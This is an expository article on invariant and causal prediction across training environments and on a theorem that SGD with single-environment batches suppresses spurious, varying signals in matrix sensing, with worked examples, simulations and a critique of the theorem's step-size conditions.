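# Implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent toward invariant or causal predictors across training environments

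## What are environments, invariant predictors and implicit bias?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure that trains most machine-learning models. It changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small sample of the training data, to lower the model's prediction error. Training data often come from several sources. Some relations in the data hold in every source, while others weaken, vanish or reverse from one source to the next. A model that relies on relations that vary can predict well on its training data and fail elsewhere.

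Statisticians and computer scientists have built training methods that reward reliance on stable relations. Separate research on the implicit bias of training algorithms studies which solution an algorithm reaches when many solutions fit the data equally well and no term in the objective favors one over another. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) connects the two by proving that, in one simplified class of models, ordinary SGD can come to rely on the stable relations without such a reward.

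### Environments and predictors

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. Hospitals are the usual example. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that workflows and patients differ between hospitals, so a variable that looks important in the hospitals studied may be of little use in a new one.

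Suppose two hospitals want to predict how many days a patient will stay, and their records contain two features: X₁, the severity of the illness on arrival, and X₂, the patient's bill. More severe illness lengthens the stay. A longer stay raises the bill, since the hospitals charge by the day, but the records don't indicate that the bill is a consequence of the stay.

For a predictor f and a loss function ℓ such as the squared error, the risk in environment e is the expected loss on a fresh example from that environment:

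Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xₑ), Yₑ)].

The pooled risk R(f) is the average of Rₑ(f) over the environments. The associational predictor minimises R(f), whatever features it uses. A causal predictor uses only the direct causes of the outcome, here severity. An invariant predictor uses features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. Wu and colleagues adopt the strict version of this condition, which requires the whole conditional distribution pₑ(y | x_S) of the outcome given the chosen features S to be the same across environments. A weaker version, natural for squared error, requires only the conditional mean to be the same.

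Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a three-variable model that fits the hospital case. Take every quantity as a deviation from its average, and let N(0, v) stand for independent Gaussian noise with variance v:

X₁ = N(0, σ²),  Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²),  X₂ = Y + N(0, 1).

The first hospital has σ² = 10 and the second σ² = 20. Least squares then gives these coefficients:

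| Features in the regression | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 1 | 1 |
| Bill only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on severity, 0.91 on the bill | 0.05 on severity, 0.95 on the bill |

Only the regression on severity alone has the same coefficient in both places. The billing rule is in fact identical in the two hospitals, but a regression from bill to stay runs against the direction of cause, and its coefficient depends on how widely the stays are spread. (Severity is invariant here in the weaker sense only, because the noise around the mean is larger in the second hospital.)

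Merging the records in equal parts gives coefficients of 1/16 on severity and 15/16 on the bill. This associational predictor has a mean squared error of about 0.94, against 15 for severity alone. It gives the cause, severity, very little weight, which is the right choice if the next patient comes from one of the same two hospitals. But if a third hospital, again with σ² = 10, treats its patients free of charge, then X₂ = 0 for everyone. The associational predictor's error rises to 18.8, while the severity-only predictor's error is 10. More records from the first two hospitals would not help, because these are already the coefficients for unlimited data. Invariance is not enough by itself either. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses no features is also invariant but has little predictive power.

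### Why invariance points to causes

The link to causation comes from structural equation models, in which an equation produces each variable from its direct causes plus noise. An intervention replaces the equation of the variable it acts on and leaves the other equations unchanged, a property called modularity. Intervening on any variable other than the outcome therefore preserves the outcome's relation to its direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) turned this old observation into a method of inference, invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*.

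Their assumption, in the linear case, is that some coefficient vector γ⋆ satisfies

Yₑ = Xₑγ⋆ + εₑ

in every environment e, where the noise εₑ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the features with non-zero coefficients. The features may otherwise have any distribution at all. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption provided that no environment intervenes on Y itself, that the noise in Y is independent of the noise in its causes (which excludes a hidden common cause), and that the data include all the direct causes. An incomplete set of causes need not be invariant, and neither need a set that swaps a direct cause for an indirect one.

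Inferring causes from invariance is harder than showing that causes are invariant, because several feature sets may be invariant at once. With a single environment and jointly Gaussian variables, every subset of features has some coefficient vector that satisfies the invariance condition. Peters and colleagues therefore test every subset S for invariance at significance level α and report only the features common to all the subsets that pass. With probability at least 1 − α, the output contains no false cause, because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, every reported feature belongs to it.

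Each new environment can break the invariance of some wrong subset of features, so adding environments can enlarge the set of identifiable causes and never shrinks it. When the environments vary too little, the procedure tends to return the empty set, which contains no false causes but is uninformative. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues show that the procedure can identify all the direct causes of Y if, for example, every other variable is the target of a separate intervention that fixes it at a value different from its usual mean. This condition is demanding, but it is sufficient rather than necessary. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two environments can be enough, however many features there are, when the environments differ by perturbations added to the features. Without the causal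 assumptions, an invariant feature need not be a cause. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) notes that it can be a downstream effect of the outcome.

### Methods that impose invariance

Searching all subsets is hopeless for images or text, and several methods write invariance into the training objective instead. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), due to Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same final predictor on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. Its practical form minimises

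Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² },

where w is a dummy factor that multiplies the prediction. If the derivative is not zero in some environment, then rescaling the prediction would lower the error there, so the predictor is not optimal there and incurs a penalty. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, applies the idea to linear regression. To the pooled squared error it adds γ times a penalty that runs over the features with non-zero coefficients and sums, over environments, the square of E[(y − βᵀx)xⱼ]. A selected feature thus incurs a cost wherever it still correlates with the prediction error. Fan and colleagues show that a large enough γ singles out the true coefficients if every feature set tainted by spurious variables has different best linear predictors in at least two environments.

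In the hospital model, the IRM derivative at the associational predictor is about +0.59 in the first hospital and −0.59 in the second, so smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first and larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives average to zero in the pooled risk, which is why the associational predictor minimises it. IRM squares the derivatives before adding them, so they cannot cancel. For the predictor that uses severity alone, with coefficient 1, the derivative is zero in each hospital. Minimising the error of the worst environment, a common alternative, does not avoid the problem in this model because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, its solutions are, under mild conditions, stationary points of a weighted average of the same risks.

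Explicit methods have their own drawbacks. Wang and colleagues report that invariant causal prediction and EILLS each took more than half an hour with 25 features, because both in effect enumerate subsets of the features. They also describe the theoretical understanding of IRM as limited. All these methods require a record of which environment each example came from, which ordinary training usually discards. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers, and so discarded the evidence of what is stable from writer to writer.

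### Stochastic gradient descent and its implicit bias

Let θ be the parameters of a model and L(θ) its average loss over all the training data. At step t, SGD takes a batch of m examples, computes the gradient gₜ of the average loss on that batch, and sets

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ.

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate, and m is the batch size. The gradient noise is the difference gₜ − ∇L(θₜ) between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data. Each step moves the parameters by η times the batch gradient, so a larger η also enlarges the random part of the step.

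The noise depends on how the batches are made. In pooled training, each batch mixes examples from all environments, and the noise is ordinary sampling error, which averages to zero and shrinks as m grows. With single-environment batches, each step uses data from one environment, and the environment changes between steps. The noise then also includes the gap between that environment's gradient and the pooled gradient, which no batch size removes. In the hospital model, this gap is the ±0.59 that pooling cancels.

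Modern models are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than the data or the true signal require, and many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. Implicit bias is the training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no term in the loss favours them.

Theorists have studied this most closely in matrix sensing, the recovery of an unknown low-rank matrix from linear measurements. The unknown is a d × d matrix X⋆ whose rank r, the number of independent directions it contains, is much smaller than d. The data are m numbers yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⋆⟩, where Aᵢ is a known matrix and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, fit a matrix of the form UUᵀ, where U is a full d × d matrix.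 With far fewer than d² measurements, countless choices of U fit the data exactly but give the wrong matrix. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent still comes close to X⋆ if it starts from U₀ = αB, where B is orthonormal and α is small. The measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. About dr² random Gaussian measurements suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the squared recovery error is proportional to α√d, so a small enough α makes it small even though U has d² parameters. The result extends to SGD if each batch is large enough to satisfy the isometry property on its own.

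The product form UUᵀ does much of the work. Li and colleagues found that gradient descent on a single matrix X, from an equally small start, reaches a solution that does not generalise. In the product form each update multiplies U by a matrix, so a direction grows in proportion to its present size. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, solve the simpler problem in which the whole target matrix is visible and the steps are infinitesimal. If the start is aligned with the target, a direction of strength σ in the target has a fitted strength w that obeys

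dw/dt = 2w(σ − w).

If w starts near α, it stays negligible until about time log(1/α)/(2σ) and then climbs quickly to σ. With α equal to one millionth, a direction with σ = 1 emerges around time 7 and one with σ = 0.1 around time 70. Between those times, the fitted matrix contains the stronger direction and almost nothing else. Directions absent from the target have σ = 0 and never grow. A smaller α widens the gaps between these times, and the rank of the matrix increases one direction at a time.

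It is less clear what quantity this process minimises. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that it is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) when training starts near zero and takes tiny steps. Li and colleagues confirmed this for measurements with the isometry property. For such measurements, the true low-rank matrix also has the smallest nuclear norm of any solution, so their result does not settle whether the bias is toward a small nuclear norm or toward low rank.

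### The running example

A bias toward low rank is not yet a bias toward invariance, since a spurious signal can have low rank as well. The smallest case that shows the difficulty comes from the simulations of Xu and colleagues. Take two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and let the outcome in environment e be

y = ⟨X, uuᵀ⟩ + sₑ⟨X, vvᵀ⟩,

where X is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries. The signal along u is invariant, with strength 1 in both environments. The signal along v is spurious: its strength sₑ is −4 in one environment and 6 in the other. Training visits the two environments equally often, so the average spurious strength is (−4 + 6)/2 = 1.

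A predictor that puts weight a on the invariant signal and b on the spurious one has squared error (1 − a)² + (sₑ − b)² in environment e. Averaged over the two environments, this is

(1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + 25.

The formula is symmetric in a and b, so the two signals are interchangeable in the pooled risk. The associational predictor is a = b = 1, with an error of 25 in each environment. The invariant predictor, a = 1 and b = 0, has errors of 16 and 36. It does worse both on average (26 against 25) and in its worse environment (36 against 25), so the reason to prefer it comes from new environments, not the training data. If the spurious strength in a new environment can be anything between −K and K, the largest possible error of a predictor with a = 1 is (K + |b|)², which is smallest at b = 0.

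Starting from a small initialization does not separate u from v. Under pooled training, the target is in effect uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Both directions have strength 1, so by the growth law above they emerge at the same time. The low-rank bias suppresses the other d − 2 directions and keeps these two. Telling them apart requires knowing that the pull along u is the same in both environments while the pull along v changes sign, and the average does not contain this information.

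## Can SGD find the invariant signal when each step uses one environment?

The difference between u and v is lost in the pooled average but remains in a gradient computed in a single environment. Xu and colleagues prove that this difference can be enough to keep the spurious signal out of the fitted model without a penalty in the loss. Their proof requires that each batch come from one environment, that the spurious signal vary strongly between environments, and that the step size lie in a suitable range.

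### The data and the algorithm

At each step t, the environment eₜ is a fresh random draw from a fixed distribution over environments, and the algorithm receives m examples from it. Example i consists of a known d × d matrix Xᵢ and the number

yᵢ = ⟨Xᵢ, A⋆⟩ + ⟨Xᵢ, Aₑ⟩, with e = eₜ.

The invariant signal is A⋆, a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix of rank r₁ that is the same in every environment. The spurious signal of environment e is Aₑ, a symmetric matrix of rank at most r₂ whose eigenvalues may have either sign. The equation has no noise term, so the sum A⋆ + Aₑ predicts the outcome perfectly within environment e, but the goal is to recover A⋆ alone.

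The fitted predictor is ⟨X, UUᵀ⟩, as in ordinary matrix sensing, where U is a full d × d matrix that starts at U₀ = αI for a small α. The loss on a batch is the usual squared error,

Lₜ(U) = (1/2m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨Xᵢ, UUᵀ⟩)²,

and the update is

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ − (η/m) Σᵢ (⟨Xᵢ, UₜUₜᵀ⟩ − yᵢ) XᵢUₜ.

(For symmetric Xᵢ, the exact gradient has a further factor of 2, which η absorbs.) Xu and colleagues call this procedure HeteroSGD. Apart from the batches, it is ordinary gradient descent on a least-squares loss. No term compares environments, and the algorithm doesn't need a label for each batch's environment. But the data must arrive grouped by environment, and shuffling would destroy that grouping. In federated learning, the data are already separate because several clients train a shared model while keeping their data on their own machines. Xu and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain learning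 in this setting.

The product UUᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so the fitted matrix can never match a negative spurious strength, such as the −4 in the running example. Xu and colleagues use this form for simplicity and note that a known technique handles the general case with a difference of two such products, UUᵀ − WWᵀ.

The running example shows what the update does. Suppose that each batch is so large that sampling error vanishes, and write the weight on the invariant signal as a = p² and the weight on the spurious signal as b = q². Both p and q start at α. A step in environment e then multiplies

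p by 1 + η(1 − p²), and q by 1 + η(sₑ − q²).

When η = 0.05 and p and q are still tiny, p grows by 5 per cent at every step, while q falls by 20 per cent where sₑ = −4 and rises by 30 per cent where sₑ = 6. The average change in q is also a rise of 5 per cent, but one step of each kind compounds to a gain of only 4 per cent. Over the same two steps p gains 10 per cent, so the spurious part grows more slowly.

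The invariant solution does not minimise the pooled risk. At a = 1 and b = 0, any small increase in b reduces the pooled error, and the same is true in general when the spurious strengths have positive means. The result therefore differs from most work on implicit bias, which concerns the choice among minimisers. The theorem describes the parameters after a set number of steps, but does not establish that they would stay there with further training.

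### The assumptions

The signals must have a particular geometry. Let U⋆ be a matrix with r₁ perpendicular columns of unit length, and V⋆ one with r₂ such columns. Xu and colleagues assume that

A⋆ = U⋆U⋆ᵀ,  Aₑ = V⋆SₑV⋆ᵀ,  ‖U⋆ᵀV⋆‖ ≤ ε₁,

where Sₑ is a symmetric r₂ × r₂ matrix of spurious strengths. In the running example, U⋆ is the vector u, V⋆ is the vector v, and Sₑ is the single number sₑ.

The equation for A⋆ gives every invariant direction the same strength, 1, mostly for convenience. A separate theorem allows unequal strengths but requires a smaller step size and stronger heterogeneity, which must grow at least as fast as the square of the rank. Xu and colleagues outline its proof, which adapts a technique that Li and colleagues developed for a single environment.

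The inequality limits the overlap between the invariant and spurious subspaces, with ε₁ = 0 when they are perpendicular. In high dimensions, unrelated directions usually satisfy it because the overlap of two randomly chosen subspaces is of order √((r₁ + r₂)/d). Features that are correlated for a reason may not satisfy it.

The equation for Aₑ is more restrictive than it looks, because V⋆ is the same in every environment. The environments may change how strongly each spurious direction affects the outcome, but they may not introduce spurious directions of their own. A further condition, diagonal dominance, also prevents them from mixing the directions they share:

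r₂² · Σ_{j≠i} |(Sₑ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ c/M₂^1.5 for every row i and every environment e,

where c is a small constant and M₂ measures the heterogeneity. Each off-diagonal entry of Sₑ links two spurious directions, so growth along one can feed growth along the other. The condition prevents the spurious part from exploding in this way. It is not just a device of the proof, since Xu and colleagues report that recovery fails in toy examples where the off-diagonal entries are of the same order as the diagonal ones.

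Heterogeneity itself enters through two numbers, M₁ and M₂. For every spurious direction i,

|(Sₑ)ᵢᵢ| < M₁ in every environment, and

Var[(Sₑ)ᵢᵢ] / (1 + |E[(Sₑ)ᵢᵢ]|) > M₂,

where the mean and variance run over the random choice of environment. The bound M₁ keeps any single step from throwing the parameters too far. The bound M₂ makes the variance of the spurious strength large relative to its mean. In the running example the largest strength is 6, the mean is 1 and the variance is 25, so M₁ must exceed 6 and M₂ can be anything below 12.5. Xu and colleagues also require M₁ to be less than a fixed multiple of M₂. Strong interventions that differ between environments could produce variation of this kind, but a spurious relation that is nearly the same everywhere fails the condition, however harmful it may later prove in a new environment.

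The measurements must have the restricted isometry property in every environment. For every matrix M of rank at most 4(r₁ + r₂),

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Xᵢ, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The error δ may be at most a constant divided by (M₂ log d)^1.5 · r₂^2.5 · √(r₁ + r₂). For symmetric Gaussian measurements, a batch size proportional to d, times a polynomial in the ranks, log d and M₂, is enough. This can be far smaller than d², so the assumption is reasonable for random designs. But it also means that the inputs look alike in every environment, up to the error δ. The environments differ in how the outcome depends on the inputs and hardly at all in the inputs themselves, whereas hospitals differ in both.

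The last assumption is that, for some large constant C, the ranks r₁ and r₂ are both at least C log⁴ d, and d is at least (r₁ + r₂)^C. Requiring ranks much smaller than the dimension is natural. The lower limit is less natural, since a single spurious direction should be easier to handle than many. The proof uses it to absorb logarithmic factors when bounding the off-diagonal entries of Sₑ. The two requirements conflict for moderate dimensions. At d = 100, log⁴ d is about 450, and even with C = 1 the conflict remains until d reaches roughly 19,000.

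The hospital example shows how restrictive these conditions are. It is a linear regression with noise, so the comparison is loose, but we can split the signals in the same way. Subtracting the causal coefficients (1, 0) from each hospital's best coefficients on severity and the bill leaves spurious parts of (−0.91, 0.91) and (−0.95, 0.95). Both lie along one direction, as the theorem requires, but that direction is at 45 degrees to the severity axis, an overlap of about 0.71 where the theorem needs almost none. The strength of the spurious part is about 1.29 in the first hospital and 1.35 in the second, with a mean of 1.3 and a variance of only about 0.001. The theorem covers spurious signals that vary widely between environments, whereas the bill is dangerous here because it almost always works in the training data.

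### The recovery theorem

The error bound combines the measurement error, the ranks and the heterogeneity in one quantity,

δ⋆ = (c′M₂ log d)^1.5 · δ · r₂² · √(r₁ + r₂),

where c′ is a constant. Suppose that the assumptions hold, that ε₁ < δ/2, and that the step size and the starting scale satisfy

24/M₂ < η < 1/(64M₁) and 1/d⁴ < α < 1/d².

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues then states that after a number of steps T of order log(1/α)/η, with probability above 0.99,

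‖U_T U_Tᵀ − A⋆‖ ≤ C · max{ δ⋆²√r₁ M₁², δ⋆M₁ } · log² d.

The norm is again the square root of the sum of squared entries, and a model that has learned nothing has an error of √r₁. For small δ, the second term in the maximum is larger, so the bound is proportional to δ. Since δ scales as √(d/m), making the batch four times as large halves the bound on the error.

The result is easier to read when the ranks and M₁ count as constants and m is much larger than d log² d. The step size can then be a constant and the number of steps of order log d. The error is at most a constant times log(d) · √(d/m), and the probability of failure is at most a constant times (d log(d)/m)^(2/5). It follows that the fitted matrix, restricted to the invariant subspace, approaches the identity, and restricted to the spurious subspace it approaches zero. So the model does more than lean toward the invariant signal: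 it recovers that signal at full strength and drops the spurious one. (Constant ranks do not sit well with the requirement that they exceed C log⁴ d, so this version gives the scaling of the result more than its exact reach.)

More data cannot reduce the guaranteed error to zero unless the two subspaces are exactly perpendicular. The bound requires ε₁ < δ/2, so δ must be more than twice the overlap ε₁, even when there are enough measurements to allow a smaller value. For randomly oriented signals, this keeps the guaranteed error from falling below order √((r₁ + r₂)/d) times the other factors in the bound, a limit that shrinks only as the dimension d grows.

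The proof splits Uₜ into three parts and follows each. The invariant part is Rₜ = UₜᵀU⋆, the spurious part is Qₜ = UₜᵀV⋆, and the rest lies in the directions that belong to neither signal. If the measurements were perfect and the subspaces perpendicular, every singular value of Rₜ would follow the same rule as p in the running example,

ρₜ₊₁ = (1 + η − ηρₜ²)ρₜ, with ρ₀ = α.

Xu and colleagues show that the true singular values stay within a sixth of this sequence until the sequence reaches about 1/3, which takes at most (5/η) log(1/α) steps. During this phase, the invariant part grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step, while the spurious part fluctuates at a low level and the remainder stays small. In a second phase, which also takes at most on the order of log(1/α)/η steps, the singular values of Rₜ approach 1 and the other two parts remain small.

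The analysis is hard because the parts interact. The random sequence of environments directly drives the spurious part, which then disturbs the other two through the measurement error and the overlap. Standard probability bounds rely on independence, so they do not apply here. The proof instead constructs a separate random sequence that depends only on the environment draws and always stays above the spurious part, so any upper bound on that sequence also bounds the spurious part.

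### Pooled training on the same data

The comparison with pooled training shows that the selection comes from drawing each batch from one environment, not from the small start or the product form. Xu and colleagues assume that the invariant and spurious subspaces are exactly perpendicular and that the average spurious matrix E[Sₑ] is the identity, so each spurious direction has the same average strength as each invariant direction, as in the running example. In pooled training, each example in a batch comes from its own random draw of the environment, and the batch size m is at least d times a polynomial in the ranks, M₁, M₂ and log d.

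Under these conditions and some further mild ones, Theorem 3 states that after order log d steps, with high probability,

‖U_T U_Tᵀ − U⋆U⋆ᵀ − V⋆V⋆ᵀ‖ → 0 as the dimension grows.

Pooled SGD thus learns the invariant signal plus the average spurious signal. It also stays away from the invariant solution throughout. At every step from 0 to T,

‖UₜUₜᵀ − A⋆‖ ≥ a constant × √min(r₁, r₂).

This second part matters because the recovery theorem also stops training after a set time. Stopping pooled training early would not do as well as using single-environment batches, because pooled training picks up the invariant and spurious signals together. While the invariant part is still small, most of A⋆ is missing from the fitted matrix, and by the time it is large, the spurious part is large as well. In the running example, both weights equal the same value w throughout, so the distance from the invariant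 solution is √((1 − w)² + w²). This distance starts near 1, falls to 0.71 at w = 1/2 and returns to 1 at the end.

The proof reduces the problem to one with a single environment. The gradient averaged over a large pooled batch is the same as if a single environment had the signal U⋆U⋆ᵀ + V⋆V⋆ᵀ and no spurious part. The recovery theorem also applies to that problem and guarantees convergence to the whole sum. A finite batch adds random error because it never contains the environments in exactly their long-run proportions. For Gaussian measurements whose distribution does not depend on the environment, Xu and colleagues show that this error is no more harmful than the ordinary measurement error once the batch is large enough.

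The argument thus depends on large batches. Xu and colleagues have no theorem for small pooled batches, but in a simulation with 80 examples per batch, the parameters settled away from both the invariant and the associational solutions.

### A two-layer network with quadratic units

Matrix sensing covers a simple kind of neural network. Take a network with d hidden units, each of which squares its input, and an output that adds the results:

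f(x) = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀx)².

Since (uⱼᵀx)² = ⟨xxᵀ, uⱼuⱼᵀ⟩, the output equals ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩, where U has columns uⱼ. Training the network is therefore matrix sensing with the measurement matrix X = xxᵀ.

Xu and colleagues let a similar network with r units generate the outcome:

y = Σ_{j≤r₁} (aⱼᵀx)² + Σ_{j>r₁} cⱼₑ (aⱼᵀx)².

The first r₁ units contribute equally in every environment. Each of the others has a coefficient cⱼₑ that depends on the environment. The invariant and spurious signals are now two separate groups of units, which makes the idea of an invariant feature more concrete. The vectors aⱼ are random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so in high dimensions they have nearly unit length and are nearly perpendicular, and the geometric assumptions hold approximately. In place of the separate bounds M₁ and M₂, the theorem requires

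max |cⱼₑ| · max(1 + |E[cⱼₑ]|) / min Var[cⱼₑ] < c₀

for a small constant c₀. With a sufficiently large batch, a small start and a suitable step size, the trained network then recovers the invariant group and leaves out the other, with probability above 0.99.

The algorithm in this case is not quite ordinary SGD. When x is Gaussian, the matrices xxᵀ lack the restricted isometry property. For any symmetric matrix M, the average of ⟨xxᵀ, M⟩xxᵀ is 2M + tr(M)I and not M, and the extra term pushes all directions up or down together. Occasional very large inputs also make the average unreliable. Xu and colleagues adopt two remedies from the earlier work of Li and colleagues. The loss ignores any example whose current prediction exceeds a threshold, and after each gradient step the algorithm divides U by

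1 − η(‖U‖² − τₑ),

where τₑ is the overall size of the signal A⋆ + Aₑ in the current environment. The division cancels the extra term.

In this version, the algorithm uses the exact value of τₑ for each environment, which would not be available in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues expect an estimate from the data to work as well, but their theorem assumes the exact value. The network's output weights are also all fixed at 1, so only one layer is trained. The result is best read as the matrix theorem in another notation. It shows that invariance can take the form of selecting some hidden units over others, but it is not evidence about networks with the usual activation functions and several trained layers.

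### Simulations

Xu and colleagues ran three sets of simulations. Two used one invariant and one spurious direction in dimension d = 100, with a starting scale of α = 0.001 and m = 8,000 Gaussian measurements per batch. The spurious strength is 1 − M or 1 + M with equal probability, so its mean is 1 and its variance is M². The running example is the case M = 5. The plots show the fraction of each signal the model has recovered.

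One set of runs varies the heterogeneity M at a fixed step size η = 0.05. With M = 1, where the strengths are 0 and 2, the model learns both signals. With M = 6, it learns the invariant signal, while the spurious one stays near zero for the 200 steps shown. The change happens fairly abruptly around M = 5. The timing of the learning agrees with the simple rule for p, which predicts that the invariant weight passes one half after about 140 steps.

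Another set of runs fixes M = 5 and varies the step size η from 0.01 to 0.09. At η = 0.01 the model again learns both signals, and at η = 0.05 and above it learns only the invariant one. The data and model are the same in all these runs, so the difference comes from the step size alone. Xu and colleagues explain that smaller steps reduce the noise from heterogeneity, so training behaves more like gradient descent on the pooled data. In both sweeps the outcome changes at about M = 5 and η = 0.05, so the running example lies close to the boundary.

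The remaining set compares single-environment batches of 2,800 measurements with pooled batches of 5,600, using three invariant directions, two spurious directions, d = 40 and a mean spurious strength of 0.5. The model recovers the invariant signal and suppresses the spurious one when trained on single-environment batches, but fits both when trained on pooled batches. Because the pooled batches are twice as large, a shortage of data cannot explain why the model fails to suppress the spurious signal.

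These simulations are cleaner than most applications in that each batch contains enough information to determine A⋆ + Aₑ exactly. A batch supplies 8,000 noiseless measurements, while a symmetric matrix has 5,050 free entries at d = 100 and 820 at d = 40. The simulations therefore test whether SGD separates invariant from spurious signals, but not whether it can do so when each batch leaves the matrix undetermined. Xu and colleagues conjecture that heterogeneity and stochasticity are both indispensable, but that over-parameterisation may not be.

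### Which step sizes does the theorem allow?

The recovery theorem describes its step size as a large constant. Xu and colleagues do not work out which numerical values their conditions permit, but the arithmetic is short. The range 24/M₂ < η < 1/(64M₁) contains a number only if

M₂ > 24 × 64 × M₁ = 1,536 M₁.

M₁ limits how large M₂ can be. M₂ is below the variance of each spurious strength, and that variance is at most M₁² because the strength never exceeds M₁ in absolute value. Hence M₁² > 1,536 M₁, so M₁ must be greater than 1,536. The step size must then be below 1/(64 × 1,536), or about 0.00001.

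By the same reasoning, every spurious direction must reach a strength of more than 1,536 in some environment, while each invariant direction has strength 1. The running example falls far short of this. With its limiting values, M₁ = 6 and M₂ = 12.5, the theorem would require η to be both above 1.92 and below 0.0026, which is impossible. The step size that works in the simulation, 0.05, is about 19 times the upper limit and 1/38 of the lower limit.

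The simulated environments have strengths 1 − M and 1 + M, so the largest strength is 1 + M and the ratio of variance to one plus the mean is M²/2. With these values, the theorem's range is empty until M reaches about 3,073.

| | Where the theorem's range first opens | Simulation near the change |
|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity M | about 3,073 | about 5 |
| Step size η | about 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| Largest change in the spurious part in one step | about 1.6 per cent | 30 per cent |
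| Steps for the invariant part to grow from α = 0.001 | about 1.4 million | about 140 |

The other assumptions are also severe at these values. Since M₂ must exceed 1,536², or about 2.4 million, the factor M₂^1.5 is at least 3.6 billion. Diagonal dominance then requires the off-diagonal entries of Sₑ to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a small constant, while the diagonal entries are in the thousands, so the spurious directions must be practically identical in every environment. The limit on the measurement error δ contains the same factor, and the necessary batch size grows as 1/δ². If the unspecified constant in that limit is near 1, each batch needs more than 10¹⁹ measurements, even before including the factors for rank and dimension.

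Much of the gap comes from slack in the proof. The upper limit on η keeps each step small enough for a simple polynomial bound on the growth of the spurious part to hold. The number 24 in the lower limit comes from the weak constant in that bound and from an allowance for measurement error and overlap. A more careful proof could loosen both limits. As it stands, the theorem shows that single-environment batches can select the invariant signal when the spurious one varies enormously. For the moderate variation in the running example, the evidence comes from simulations, which also start from a larger α and use smaller ranks than the theorem permits.

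## Why does switching between environments suppress the varying signal?

The mechanism behind the recovery theorem shows up in a single number, the spurious part q of the running example, whose square is the weight on the spurious signal. If ξ is the strength of that signal in the environment of the current step, −4 or 6, then with very large batches the update is

q ← q(1 + ηξ − ηq²).

The invariant part p follows the same rule with ξ = 1. While q is small, each step in effect multiplies it by 1 + ηξ, so after many steps q is its starting value times the product of these factors.

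### Growth rates in the running example

At η = 0.05, q typically grows by about 2 per cent a step, while p grows by 5 per cent. At η = 0.1, the spurious factors are 0.6 and 1.6. Their product is 0.96, so q shrinks by about 2 per cent a step while p grows by 10 per cent.

The difference arises because equal moves up and down do not cancel under multiplication: (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x². Doubling η doubles the average growth but quadruples the reduction caused by the swings, so above some step size the reduction exceeds the growth. The threshold satisfies (1 − 4η)(1 + 6η) = 1, which gives η = 1/12 and factors of 2/3 and 3/2.

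| Step size | Spurious factors | Typical change in q per step | Change in p per step | Steps for p to grow 1,000-fold | Steps for q to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 and 1.06 | +0.9% | +1% | 694 | 792 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 and 1.3 | +2% | +5% | 142 | 352 |
| 1/12 | 2/3 and 3/2 | 0 | +8.3% | 86 | no typical growth |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 1.6 | −2% | +10% | 72 | typically shrinks |

For general strengths 1 − M and 1 + M, the same calculation gives a threshold of η = 2/(M² − 1). More variation between the environments therefore lowers the step size needed for suppression.

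This arithmetic depends on how widely a signal's strength varies compared with its mean, not on whether the signal is causal. A causal feature whose effect swung between −4 and 6 would shrink in the same way, and a spurious feature with a steady strength of 1 would grow just as p does.

### What early stopping can hide

At η = 0.05 the spurious part still grows, but more slowly than the invariant part. If both start at 0.001 and training stops at step 200, the model has learned the invariant signal almost completely, while q has typically reached about 0.05, which is a weight of 0.0025. On a plot of the two weights, this run looks much the same as one in which the spurious signal is dying out.

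Some of the simulations by Xu and colleagues fall in this range. They report that step sizes of 0.05 and above eliminate the spurious signal when M = 5, but in the one-coordinate model the signal shrinks only at step sizes above 0.083. At their step size of η = 0.05, it would shrink only if M exceeded 6.4. At M = 6, q still grows by about 0.6 per cent a step and would take about 1,100 steps to grow a thousandfold, but the plot covers only 200. The apparent transition near M = 5 is therefore better read as the point where growth becomes too slow to see in 200 steps.

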